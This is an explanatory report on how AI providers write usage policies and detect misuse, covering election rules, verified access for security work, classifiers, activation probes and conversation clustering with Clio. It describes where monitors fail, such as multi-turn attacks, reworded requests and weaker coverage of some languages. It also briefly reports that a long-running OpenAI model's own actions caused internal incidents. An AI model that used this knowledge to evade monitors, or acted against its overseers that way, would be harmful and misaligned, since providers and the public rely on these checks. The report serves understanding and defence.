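OpenAI says the ban is meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. In October the company confirmed in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it was keeping the ban for the midterms. The ban applies to supporters as well as official campaigns. In January 2024 OpenAI barred the start-up Delphi, which had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a group that backed him. The group planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*.

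Anthropic began with a similar ban and has loosened it twice. Its June 2024 policy prohibited promoting any "political candidate, party, issue or position", as well as lobbying. The company explained the first change in *Usage policy update* (2025) and the second in *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026).

| In force from | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| September 15, 2025 | Honest campaigning and lobbying allowed; deception, disruption and voter targeting still prohibited | Users said the blanket ban also got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing |
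| November 12, 2026 | Rules on fake personas, fake outlets and similar deception collected in one section, which covers politics and business alike | The old rules were scattered across four sections, and Anthropic had seen propaganda offices and commercial firms run such networks |

The November revision also removed a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, found this by comparing the old and new texts.

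Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes if they are made "in order to deceive". It applies the same condition to impersonating a real person and to passing AI text off as entirely human work. It has no rule against campaigning itself. Google last revised the policy in December 2024, and said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it was simplifying the language without adding rules or changing enforcement.

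Based on their wording, the three policies would treat four requests from a campaign as follows, assuming the campaign obtained any voter data lawfully.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech for the candidate to deliver | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Truthful emails, signed by the campaign and tailored to each voter | Prohibited | Allowed since November 2026 | Allowed |
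| Automated calls that tell voters they are hearing an AI | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hundreds of comments from invented voters | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

OpenAI's rule is the easiest to check from conversation records. Five hundred emails that ask people to vote for a candidate break it whether or not they are honest, so a detector needs only the text. Under the other two policies, a provider has to find out whether somebody is deceiving voters. That may depend on who sent the emails and whose name appeared on them, which may not appear in the conversation.

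But the narrower rules fit the known cases better. The influence operations that providers have exposed relied on invented journalists, fake experts and hidden sponsors, none of which is necessary for an honest campaign email. OpenAI's ban therefore stops much harmless work in exchange for easier enforcement. Anthropic's choice makes more work for its investigators. Until November 2026, they could act on the tailoring of messages to individual voters' profiles as a violation in itself. Now they also need evidence of something else, such as a false claim or a fake account.

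Anthropic's new section on deceptive campaigns draws heavily on recent cases. It covers networks of supposedly independent websites, like the one Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency. It also forbids selling such a network as a service, as the Istanbul company behind the Malaysian platform did. Another new rule covers filling the web with misleading material so that search engines and AI systems will repeat it. Anthropic says its policy already prohibited the fake accounts and news sites it had found, but two labellers could easily have put the same fake news site under different headings. A single section should make their decisions more consistent.

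Anthropic also tests whether its models follow its election rules. Its *Election safeguards update* describes a test of 600 prompts, half harmful and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. The legitimate half includes requests for campaign content, which Anthropic's rules prohibited in 2024. The test is good evidence that the models can follow the current rules when a request is clear, but it provides little evidence of how they respond when users hide their purpose.

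### Verified access for security work

A security tester who breaks into a bank's network with the bank's permission may do exactly what a thief would do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* therefore prohibits finding or exploiting weaknesses in a system without its owner's authorisation, but exempts lawful work on one's own systems or with the owner's consent. Claude cannot check whether the owner has consented, and both the extortionist of August 2025 and the Chinese espionage group GTG-1002 claimed to be doing legitimate security work.

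Anthropic blocks some security requests by default and relaxes the blocks for people who have proved who they are. Its Cyber Verification Program has had three levels since October 2026 (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

| Level | Who can join | Work it is meant for | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a weakness is real | Two days |
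| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks and the development of tools for them | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Individuals must provide a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must provide their registration details, and those seeking Red Team Access must also provide evidence of real testing work. For example, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation must be at least a year old, employ at least two certified testers and supply either a recent client reference or a redacted document from a job.

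Members must also protect their accounts. Those on the first level must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 they can no longer use long-lived keys. This is sensible, since attackers such as the French-speaking activist have already used stolen keys, and a key with relaxed safeguards would be even more useful to them.

Suppose a hospital's security engineer hears of a flaw in the appointment system and asks Claude to demonstrate that an intruder could exploit it. If the engineer is unverified, Claude's safeguards may block the request. The engineer can still ask Claude to review the code and fix known problems. Anthropic does not treat a block as proof of a violation, but disguising the request to get past the block would be one, because the policy prohibits deliberately bypassing safeguards.

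Defense Access permits the same request and Claude should help, although Anthropic warns that its safeguards still block some legitimate requests at every level. A full test attack on the hospital's network would require Red Team Access. If the engineer worked for an outside testing firm, the firm would also need separate approval to serve customers. No level permits attacks that overload a system until it stops working, or any request with a stated malicious purpose.

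Verification establishes who the engineer is but not who owns the system under attack. A verified engineer could use Claude to attack another hospital, and the conversation might look almost the same. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can look for such abuse, and it can withdraw access. The programme's main benefit is that attackers can no longer get the most dangerous help just by claiming to be testers. They would have to obtain a real identity that passes the checks or take over a verified member's account.

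OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified individuals access to its most capable models for defensive work. OpenAI has offered it to registered makers of voting systems in the United States. By October 2026, OpenAI was also offering these companies and state election authorities free special access to models for cyber defence. Anthropic has a second verification programme for the life sciences, where a question about a virus raises much the same problem.

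Some security professionals dislike these checks. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to bank identity checks, which flag customers who depart from a normal pattern. Professional security testers do so every day because their job is to attack systems. Helton also finds it unclear whether Anthropic wants to prevent harm or to protect itself from liability for future break-ins. The checks could serve both purposes, and the burden on honest testers is the same in either case.

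### Vague rules and who sets them

Critics also object that broad rules are vague and unevenly enforced, and that companies write them alone. The wording of the policies supports the complaint about vagueness. Anthropic prohibits "deceptive or misleading information about a group, entity, or person", which, read literally, includes a polite but false excuse for missing a friend's party. OpenAI prohibits "academic dishonesty" without explaining where help with an essay becomes cheating. Broad wording lets a provider act against schemes that nobody thought to list, but users have to guess where the limit is.

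The companies can also make exceptions. Google may allow a prohibited use if the public benefits substantially outweigh the harm, and OpenAI can exempt particular partners case by case. Outsiders cannot see customers' records, so they can hardly tell whether two customers who did the same thing were treated the same way.

Anthropic's latest revision gives it more discretion. Rijo points out that the company used to reserve the right to restrict or close an account if it learned of a violation, and now only has to suspect one. It also added milder measures, including a warning. The new wording is probably closer to how detection works, since a classifier produces a score and investigators rarely see all of a customer's activity. But it is worse for customers who have done nothing wrong, because the contract now gives them less to cite.

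Providers reply that they revise the rules when users object, as Anthropic did when it relaxed its blanket ban on campaigning. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" and says it consults policymakers, specialists and civil society groups. OpenAI says it updates its rules partly to keep them from being too restrictive, and it lets users appeal. This is a better answer to the criticism that the rules are rigid than to the criticism that companies set them alone, because each company still chooses whom to consult and whether to take the advice. Percy Liang, who directs a Stanford centre for research on such models, made a similar point when he welcomed the 2022 recommendations, writing that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

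Government customers may want providers to remove restrictions that limit state power. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry in a database that tracks policy changes. Anthropic's current policy allows contracts that adapt the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if Anthropic judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

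## Classifiers that flag messages

No provider has enough staff to check every conversation against its usage policy, so classifiers do most of the checking. Each classifier gives a score, often between 0 and 1, and the system flags anything that scores above a threshold the provider has chosen. Because misuse is so rare, most flags can still be wrong, and much engineering since 2022 has gone into reducing these false positives.

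### From a rule to labelled examples

OpenAI's *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an early and detailed account of how a provider can train a classifier on its own live traffic. It describes the model behind the company's Moderation endpoint, which developers use to check text.

They first divided undesired content into sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. They graded the first three by severity, so that labellers could separate an insulting stereotype about an ethnic group from a call to kill its members. The finished model gives eight scores, one for each of the five categories and one each for the most severe grade of sexual content, hate and violence. Fixed definitions make labels more consistent, but they ignore some of the context. For example, "I will kill you" counts as violence under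 these rules, even though it could be a line in a novel. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism and child safety test the definitions in its policies with difficult prompts, and the results feed into its detection systems.

People then label samples according to the definitions. OpenAI's team met regularly to discuss ambiguous cases and wrote its decisions into the labelling instructions. If one sample in a thousand is a violation, a labeller who marks everything as harmless is right 99.9% of the time, so a random audit would show high accuracy even though the labeller missed every violation. For each category, the team instead audited ten samples that labellers had marked as violations and ten that the current model had scored above 50%. It also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it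 to score the other half. When a model's prediction conflicted with a label, the team treated the label as suspect. It checked a random portion of the suspect labels, and if more than 30% of those were wrong, people relabelled all the suspect samples.

Training adjusts a language model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible, but the model can learn the wrong pattern. An early version flagged the words "all immigrants" on their own, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing them were hateful. Another gave high hate scores to text with a "#", probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets. The team corrected such errors with artificial examples, such as the same insult aimed at an ethnic group and at a blanket, so that neither the insult nor the group's name alone was enough for a high score.

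### Finding rare violations in live traffic

The hardest part was getting enough violations to train the classifier. Of the user prompts OpenAI sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At that rate, labellers would have to read almost six million random prompts to find a thousand hateful threats.

OpenAI's answer was active learning, in which the current model helps to choose what people label next. The team drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored everything with its latest classifier. It then selected samples for labelling in three ways:

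- at random, to keep some data that resembled ordinary traffic
- from those with high scores, which were likely to be violations
- from those with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain

The team also weighted groups of samples by the square root of their size to limit the influence of the largest sources. A group a hundred times larger than another got only ten times the weight.

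To test whether active learning was worth the effort, Markov and colleagues trained one series of models with it and another with random samples. Both started from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the latest model scored 500,000 production samples and people labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the samples chosen by active learning broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The last two columns of the table convert the published percentages into the number of examples in a batch of 2,000.

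| Category | Random | Active learning | Random, per 2,000 | Active learning, per 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 30 | 511 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11 | 128 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 5 | 48 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 | 37 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | Fewer than 1 | 13 |

Models trained with active learning also improved more in every category when tested on about 5,500 other production samples. A random set of that size would contain only one or two hateful threats, so the results for the rarest categories are reliable only if the set had a higher share of violations than ordinary traffic. The label counts in the table do not have this weakness.

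Active learning can miss some kinds of violations because it mostly finds more of what the classifier already partly detects. Violations that the classifier scores close to zero can enter the training data only through the random samples, where they are as rare as they are in overall traffic.

Models trained on public datasets did badly on OpenAI's traffic, although these datasets would have been a much cheaper source of examples. The team compared three training sets: about 90,000 public examples, the same examples plus 69,000 artificial ones, and both of these plus 60,000 labelled production samples. It scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precise a classifier stays as it catches more of the violations. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the proportion of violations in the data.

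| Category | Public data | With artificial examples | With production samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

The gain in the last column probably depended more on the origin of the data than on the amount, since adding 69,000 artificial examples had hardly helped with self-harm. Some of the gain may still come from having more data of any kind. The public examples were mostly short texts, often from Wikipedia or Twitter, while production prompts were much longer and often included worked examples for GPT-3 to imitate. Public datasets also used different definitions. In March 2022, OpenAI had similarly complained that prompts in academic safety tests often differed in style from real ones.

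One training method pushes a model to treat public and production text alike. It raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281 when only public data had labels, but only from 0.621 to 0.632 when labelled production samples were available.

Later work on other detectors supports the same conclusion. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that training on deployment samples improved detection, and that two designs worked better with a mix of synthetic and deployment data than with deployment data alone. Providers therefore have another reason to keep customers' text besides investigating past abuse. Customers with zero retention leave no stored conversations to label, so classifiers may work less well on their traffic.

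### Thresholds and actions

Lowering a trained classifier's threshold raises its recall, the share of misuse it flags, but also makes it flag more harmless conversations. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to miss misuse compared with flagging a harmless conversation, which is a matter of judgement.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors for requests to Gemini for help with hacking. The team chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted average of several error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. Because real attacks are very rare, they wanted the system to almost never flag ordinary users, and they accepted that it would sometimes flag someone who asked how a famous data breach had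 happened. A professional security tester, who often asks such questions, might have chosen different weights.

A threshold that produces few false alarms per message can still produce far too many over a long session. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent, a programmer who exchanges 200 harmless messages with a coding agent has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, mistakes cluster in certain sessions, so fewer people are affected, but those people are flagged repeatedly.

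The provider also has to decide how to respond to a high score. It can just log the score, which doesn't interrupt the user and lets an investigator look for repeated flags later. It can send the conversation to a person or a stronger model for review. Or it can block the request, which stops harm immediately but also interrupts users who were flagged by mistake. A provider can use all three responses with different thresholds, for example by logging everything that scores above 0.5, reviewing everything above 0.8 and blocking only what scores above 0.98.

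Blocking has to be fast. When OpenAI delays an answer to check it and the answer fails, the user sees none of it. Anthropic's blocks on hacking also apply to each request as it arrives, according to Guru and colleagues.

### Why most flags are wrong

A short formula shows how rarity affects a classifier. Let *p* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. Of all conversations, a share *rp* are misuse that the classifier catches, and a share *f*(1 − *p*) are harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore:

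precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If 1,000 of 10 million conversations are misuse, *p* is 0.01%. A classifier with 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate catches 900 of the 1,000. It also flags about 50,000 of the 9,999,000 harmless conversations. Its precision is therefore about 1.8%, and a reviewer of the flags would read around 55 harmless conversations for every real case.

Better recall would hardly help, since even a classifier that caught all 1,000 cases would have a precision of only 2%. Halving the false positive rate would nearly double the precision, to 3.5%. For about half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate has to fall to roughly the base rate, 0.01% in this example.

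Few classifiers are that precise on their own, so providers use two. Suppose a slower, more accurate model checks everything the first classifier flagged, with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate.

| | Misuse | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | |
| Flagged by the first classifier | 900 | About 50,000 | 1.8% |
| Still flagged after the careful check | 810 | About 1,000 | 45% |

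The careful model reads only about 0.5% of the traffic, so it can be much larger. However, it wrongly clears 90 real cases, on top of the 100 that the first classifier missed.

This calculation assumes that the two models make independent errors, which they almost certainly do not. Something in each of the 50,000 harmless conversations looked like misuse to the first model, and the same features can mislead the careful model too. Many of these conversations will be from nurses asking about fatal doses or students learning how break-ins work. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model used as a classifier, wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14% of harmless questions that resembled attacks. If the careful model also kept 14% of the harmless conversations it received, about 7,000 would remain, and precision would be about 10% instead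 of 45%.

The same overlap helps with real misuse. The 900 cases the first classifier caught are probably the more obvious ones, so the careful model may recognise more than 90% of them, which would raise the combined recall above 81%. A provider has to test both models together on its own traffic to learn the actual figures.

Whether 45% or even 10% precision is good enough depends on what the provider does with a flag. 1,000 mistakes in 10 million conversations may be acceptable if each one means only a single refused answer. But if the provider closes flagged accounts, most of the people punished at 10% precision would be innocent.

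### Models that apply a written policy

An ordinary classifier learns a rule only through examples. If the provider changes the rule, people have to label new examples and engineers have to retrain the classifier. A newer kind of classifier receives the written policy along with the text it judges.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that work this way. They output a decision and the reasoning that led to it. They are versions of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI first trained by rewarding it for reaching the same judgements as human experts. OpenAI often applies strict policies when it launches a model and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks, which takes less time when it can edit a policy instead of retraining a classifier.

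The flexibility takes a lot of computing. In some recent launches, OpenAI has used up to 16% of total computing for this kind of safety reasoning. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out anything on the subject and gives only that to Safety Reasoner. The small classifiers can raise many false alarms without causing much trouble because they only decide what gets a closer look. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that also reviews how companies screen traffic, describes the same arrangement for biological misuse of OpenAI's GPT-5 thinking models, where it covers user messages, tool calls and final answers. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner alongside the conversation so the user doesn't have to wait, and intervenes if Safety Reasoner finds something unsafe.

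OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the larger model 46.3% on an internal test, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for GPT-5 thinking. The test gives the model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if it is right under every one, so accuracy on a single policy can be much higher than these scores. With ten policies, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would get all ten right less than half the time.

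On the public dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, the larger model had an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 combines precision and recall, so it depends on how common violations are in the test data. The same model would score much lower on live traffic, where violations are rarer.

OpenAI has also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform a model that reasons from a written policy. A dedicated classifier is therefore often the better choice for a well-known kind of misuse with plenty of examples. A model that applies a written policy is most useful when a rule is new or likely to change. The model's written reasoning is useful to a reviewer but not entirely trustworthy, because it can include rules that are not in the policy.

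### Probes inside the model

The screens that need the least extra computation reuse what the model has already computed. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about what the text means. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input instead of the text.

A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation again, but a probe adds only a small calculation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a simple probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) had earlier found that simple probes performed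 about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model being protected.

Anthropic's first system for blocking answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. But it required 23.7% more computing and raised the share of refused requests on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, so Anthropic turned to probes. In the newer system, a probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier, and a weighted combination of the two scores decides the outcome. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that this system requires about 1% more computing.

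Anthropic tried the new system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system marked under 1% of those exchanges for refusal, or 0.05% of all traffic. Some of that 0.05% may have been real misuse, so the false positive rate could be lower. The often-quoted fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% somewhat overstates the progress, because Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and two intermediate designs refused less than 0.04%. The large gain was in compute, since the new system needed about a fortieth as much as the first intermediate design, which used a separate language model to check every exchange.

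They also found that a probe and a separate classifier work well together because each could make up for some of the other's mistakes. Their scores agreed less than those of two separate classifiers did, even though both had learned from the same kind of data. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone. The comparison used deliberate attacks, so it is evidence about missed attacks. It does not show whether the probe and the classifier also raise false alarms about different people.

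Google has deployed probes for Gemini too. Kramár and colleagues compared their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the full text of each prompt.

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks in short prompts missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
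| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The long prompts in the test were often close to a million tokens, and a simpler probe that averaged its scores over the whole text missed 99% of the attacks because thousands of harmless lines outweighed the few harmful ones. The chosen probe instead uses the highest score from any short stretch of text. Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system used the probe's result when its score was very low or very high, and used Flash otherwise. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

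In the newest work, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the company Reflection AI (2026) trained a probe to detect hacking in long sessions where a model uses tools. Many earlier teams gave each turn or conversation a single label. Alfano and colleagues instead had a language model label more than a million separate passages, so that the probe could learn where in a session the harm occurred.

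The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test and flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions, which were difficult to classify. At the same setting, Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that judged the text passage by passage, caught 72.7% of the harmful passages. The probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 everyday coding sessions. At that rate, 10 million sessions would still produce 56,000 false alarms, so a provider would need a second check. Kimi K3 and two other general-purpose models flagged less than 0.1% of the everyday sessions, but they judged each session as a whole.

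The 93.1% figure probably overstates how well the probe performs, because the labelling model left out passages it could not clearly classify, which are the hardest for any detector. Sessions from real deployment were also harder than synthetic ones. When Alfano and colleagues tested single requests instead of long sessions, the general-purpose models raised fewer false alarms than the probe.

The probe only slightly reduced the amount of text the model could produce. With 64 people using the system at once, the reduction was 4.8% if the probe shared the model's hardware and 0.6% if it had an extra processor of its own.

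### What message scores miss

A classifier that scores one message at a time misses the misuse described earlier, in which each request looks harmless by itself. Scoring the whole conversation helps only partly. Google's probe missed attacks that built up over several turns about three times as often as it missed attacks in a single short prompt.

Hacking agents like the one GTG-1002 ran pose the same difficulty, since each step can look ordinary on its own. Anthropic is therefore developing signals for whole sequences of steps, according to Guru and colleagues. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after a long-running model's own actions caused incidents inside the company. It paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the monitoring to assess what outcome a series of actions was working toward, as well as whether each action was allowed.

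Classifiers are probably also less accurate in languages other than English. Only about 5% of the samples used to train OpenAI's 2022 classifier were in other languages, and Markov and colleagues had not rigorously tested it on them. Current models know many more languages, but not equally well. On a translated exam of general knowledge, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 85% in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. The exam did not test classification, so it is only indirect evidence, but a model that understands a language less well will probably also judge messages in it less well. Providers may then undercount misuse in some countries and wrongly flag honest users there more often. Few error rates by language have been published, though they would settle this.

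People who know a classifier is in use also reword their requests to avoid it, and every system discussed here misses some of the reworded requests.

New kinds of misuse are the most basic gap, because a classifier scores messages only for categories that somebody has already defined. For example, OpenAI's early classifier for political text could not have revealed the abuse in AI Dungeon. Models that apply a written policy make it faster to detect more of a problem once somebody has discovered it, but they don't remove the need for that discovery. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes its investigators as a safety net for harms that the company's standard detection does not catch. The investigators use tools that summarise many conversations and look for patterns that nobody has named yet. Once they name one, engineers can collect examples and train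 a detector, as Anthropic did when it extended its classifiers and probes after the study of 832 banned accounts.

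## Finding unknown misuse by summarising and grouping conversations

Finding misuse that no classifier covers requires looking at conversations that no classifier flagged. People send Claude millions of messages a day. Nearly all are harmless, and many contain things the user would not want a stranger to read. Anthropic therefore has language models do most of the reading. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and staff look at descriptions of the groups. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes this system, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights.

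### How Clio works

Clio takes a sample of conversations, usually a random one, and processes it in five steps.

1. **Facets.** A facet is one attribute of a conversation. Software counts simple ones, such as the number of turns. For others, a small model answers a question about the conversation, such as what the user wanted overall, in at most two sentences and without names or other identifying details.
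2. **Vectors.** An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they share few words.
3. **Clusters.** An algorithm called k-means picks a number of centres, *k*, and assigns each summary to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its summaries and repeats the process until the groups settle.
4. **Names.** A larger model reads 50 random summaries from a cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside it. It writes a short name and a two-sentence description that fit the cluster but not its neighbours.
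5. **Hierarchy.** A large sample can produce thousands of clusters, so the model sorts them into broader categories, and those into broader ones still, until there are a few dozen at the top.

Anthropic does not publish its values of *k*, because doing so would reveal how much coordinated activity could go on without forming its own cluster. In 2024 a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, nearly all of it for the first step. A person reading one conversation a minute would need almost 1,700 hours to read them all.

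### An invented example

Suppose a provider's sample includes these messages, each from a different account.

| Account | Message | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write a friendly review of a plumber in Leeds who came out on a Sunday | Write a positive review of a plumber |
| B | I need 80 words praising an emergency plumber in Bristol, mention the fair price | Write a positive review of a plumber |
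| C | Make this sound natural: Cardiff, arrived fast, very polite, fixed the boiler | Improve a positive review of a plumber |
| D | My plumber in York was wonderful, how should I thank him online? | Write a positive review of a plumber |
| E | How do I stop a kitchen tap dripping? | Repair a dripping tap |

Any of these could come from an ordinary customer, and they contain nothing for a classifier to flag. Clio would put A to D in one cluster. If that cluster holds 900 conversations from 600 accounts, while the cluster for electricians holds 12, somebody is probably selling fake reviews. A search for repeated text would miss the connection because the messages share so little wording. But D is a real customer, so a person has to check the accounts before the provider bans anyone.

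### Tests of accuracy

Tamkin and colleagues tested separate steps by hand and the whole system on synthetic conversations whose topics they knew.

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the summary accurate? | 100 random conversations and 100 flagged ones | 93% of the random ones, 98% of the flagged ones |
| Does the conversation belong in its cluster? | 5,904 assignments | About 3% did not clearly belong |
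| Does Clio recover ordinary topics? | 19,476 synthetic conversations in 20 categories | 94% in the right category |
| Does Clio recover harmful topics? | 19,488 synthetic conversations in 18 categories | 84% in the right category |

Accuracy on ordinary topics was above 92% in each of the 15 languages tested. The 84% accuracy on harmful topics matters more for finding misuse. Tamkin and colleagues attributed the lower accuracy partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful subjects, which affected both the summaries and the synthetic conversations, and partly to overlapping categories. Real conversations are probably harder to sort, because Claude wrote each synthetic conversation to fit a particular topic.

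### Spam, role-play and reselling

Anthropic used Clio to find several groups of accounts that were abusing Claude. In one cluster, many accounts were asking for search engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke a rule, but staff examined the accounts, found that they were coordinated, and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic does not generally close an account for one explicit conversation, but it removed these because they were working together. Clio also flagged several high-traffic accounts, whose owners turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

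Staff reviewed the accounts in all these cases, and Anthropic takes no automatic action based on clusters alone. It has not published how many accounts were involved or how long they had been active. The cases show that grouping can find such networks, but not what share it finds.

Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic looked for unknown dangers by having a model pick out conversations about American politics and then running Clio on them. Most of the election-related activity it removed was a familiar violation, general campaigning such as writing campaign material, which its policy still prohibited at the time.

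### Checking the classifiers

Grouping can also reveal mistakes in existing classifiers. Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, from 1 to 5. For each cluster, Anthropic compared the average rating with the share of conversations its safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (correlation 0.71), and staff could concentrate on the clusters where they differed.

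The classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a résumé, possibly because résumés are full of personal details and Anthropic prohibits tracking people. They also flagged harmless security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an extremely sexual and violent novel, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

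Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's rating as the correct answer. The ratings agreed fairly well with people's in a check of 200 conversations, but they come from a single model. When a rating and a classifier disagree, a person has to decide which is wrong, and the comparison cannot reveal misuse that both missed. A harmful request that the classifier failed to flag did not necessarily succeed, because Claude may have refused it.

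### Summaries of summaries

Clio looks for patterns across many users, so it is less suited to judging what one customer has done over hundreds of exchanges. This became a problem in October 2024, when Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer. A request to click a button on a website may come from a developer testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and a classifier given only one click cannot tell which.

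*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues in February 2025, describes Anthropic's solution. A model first reduces each exchange, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens on what the user wanted and what happened. Hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, fit into one prompt, so a model can read them together and report on the overall pattern. For a click farm, the report might describe thousands of visits to advertisements, each with a single click.

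The report also grades any harm and cites specific exchanges. A reviewer reads the report first and, if it seems to describe a violation, reads the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. This makes it practical to review a whole account or an agent's long session without reading all of it.

The model has instructions to flag a list of known harms and anything else that is overtly harmful. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. Apart from the work of known testers, the most harmful behaviour Sumers and colleagues had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

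Staff judged 96% of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. The reports on whole accounts are harder to check. Sumers and colleagues found them highly reliable, but reviewers opened the original exchanges only if a report made them suspect misuse, so the check could catch false alarms but was unlikely to catch misuse that a report left out. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), an outside test, found that hierarchical summarisation improved the detection of harmful computer tasks, especially when a newer Claude model did the monitoring.

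Anthropic used Clio, hierarchical summarisation and classifiers in the investigations behind its March 2025 threat report. The most novel case was a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake political accounts on X and Facebook. Claude wrote the accounts' replies and also decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The other cases were an attempt to collect leaked passwords for security cameras, a recruitment scam aimed at job seekers in Eastern Europe, and a novice building malware. Anthropic did not specify which method led to which case, so the report is weak evidence of how much each contributed.

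### Privacy in research and in enforcement

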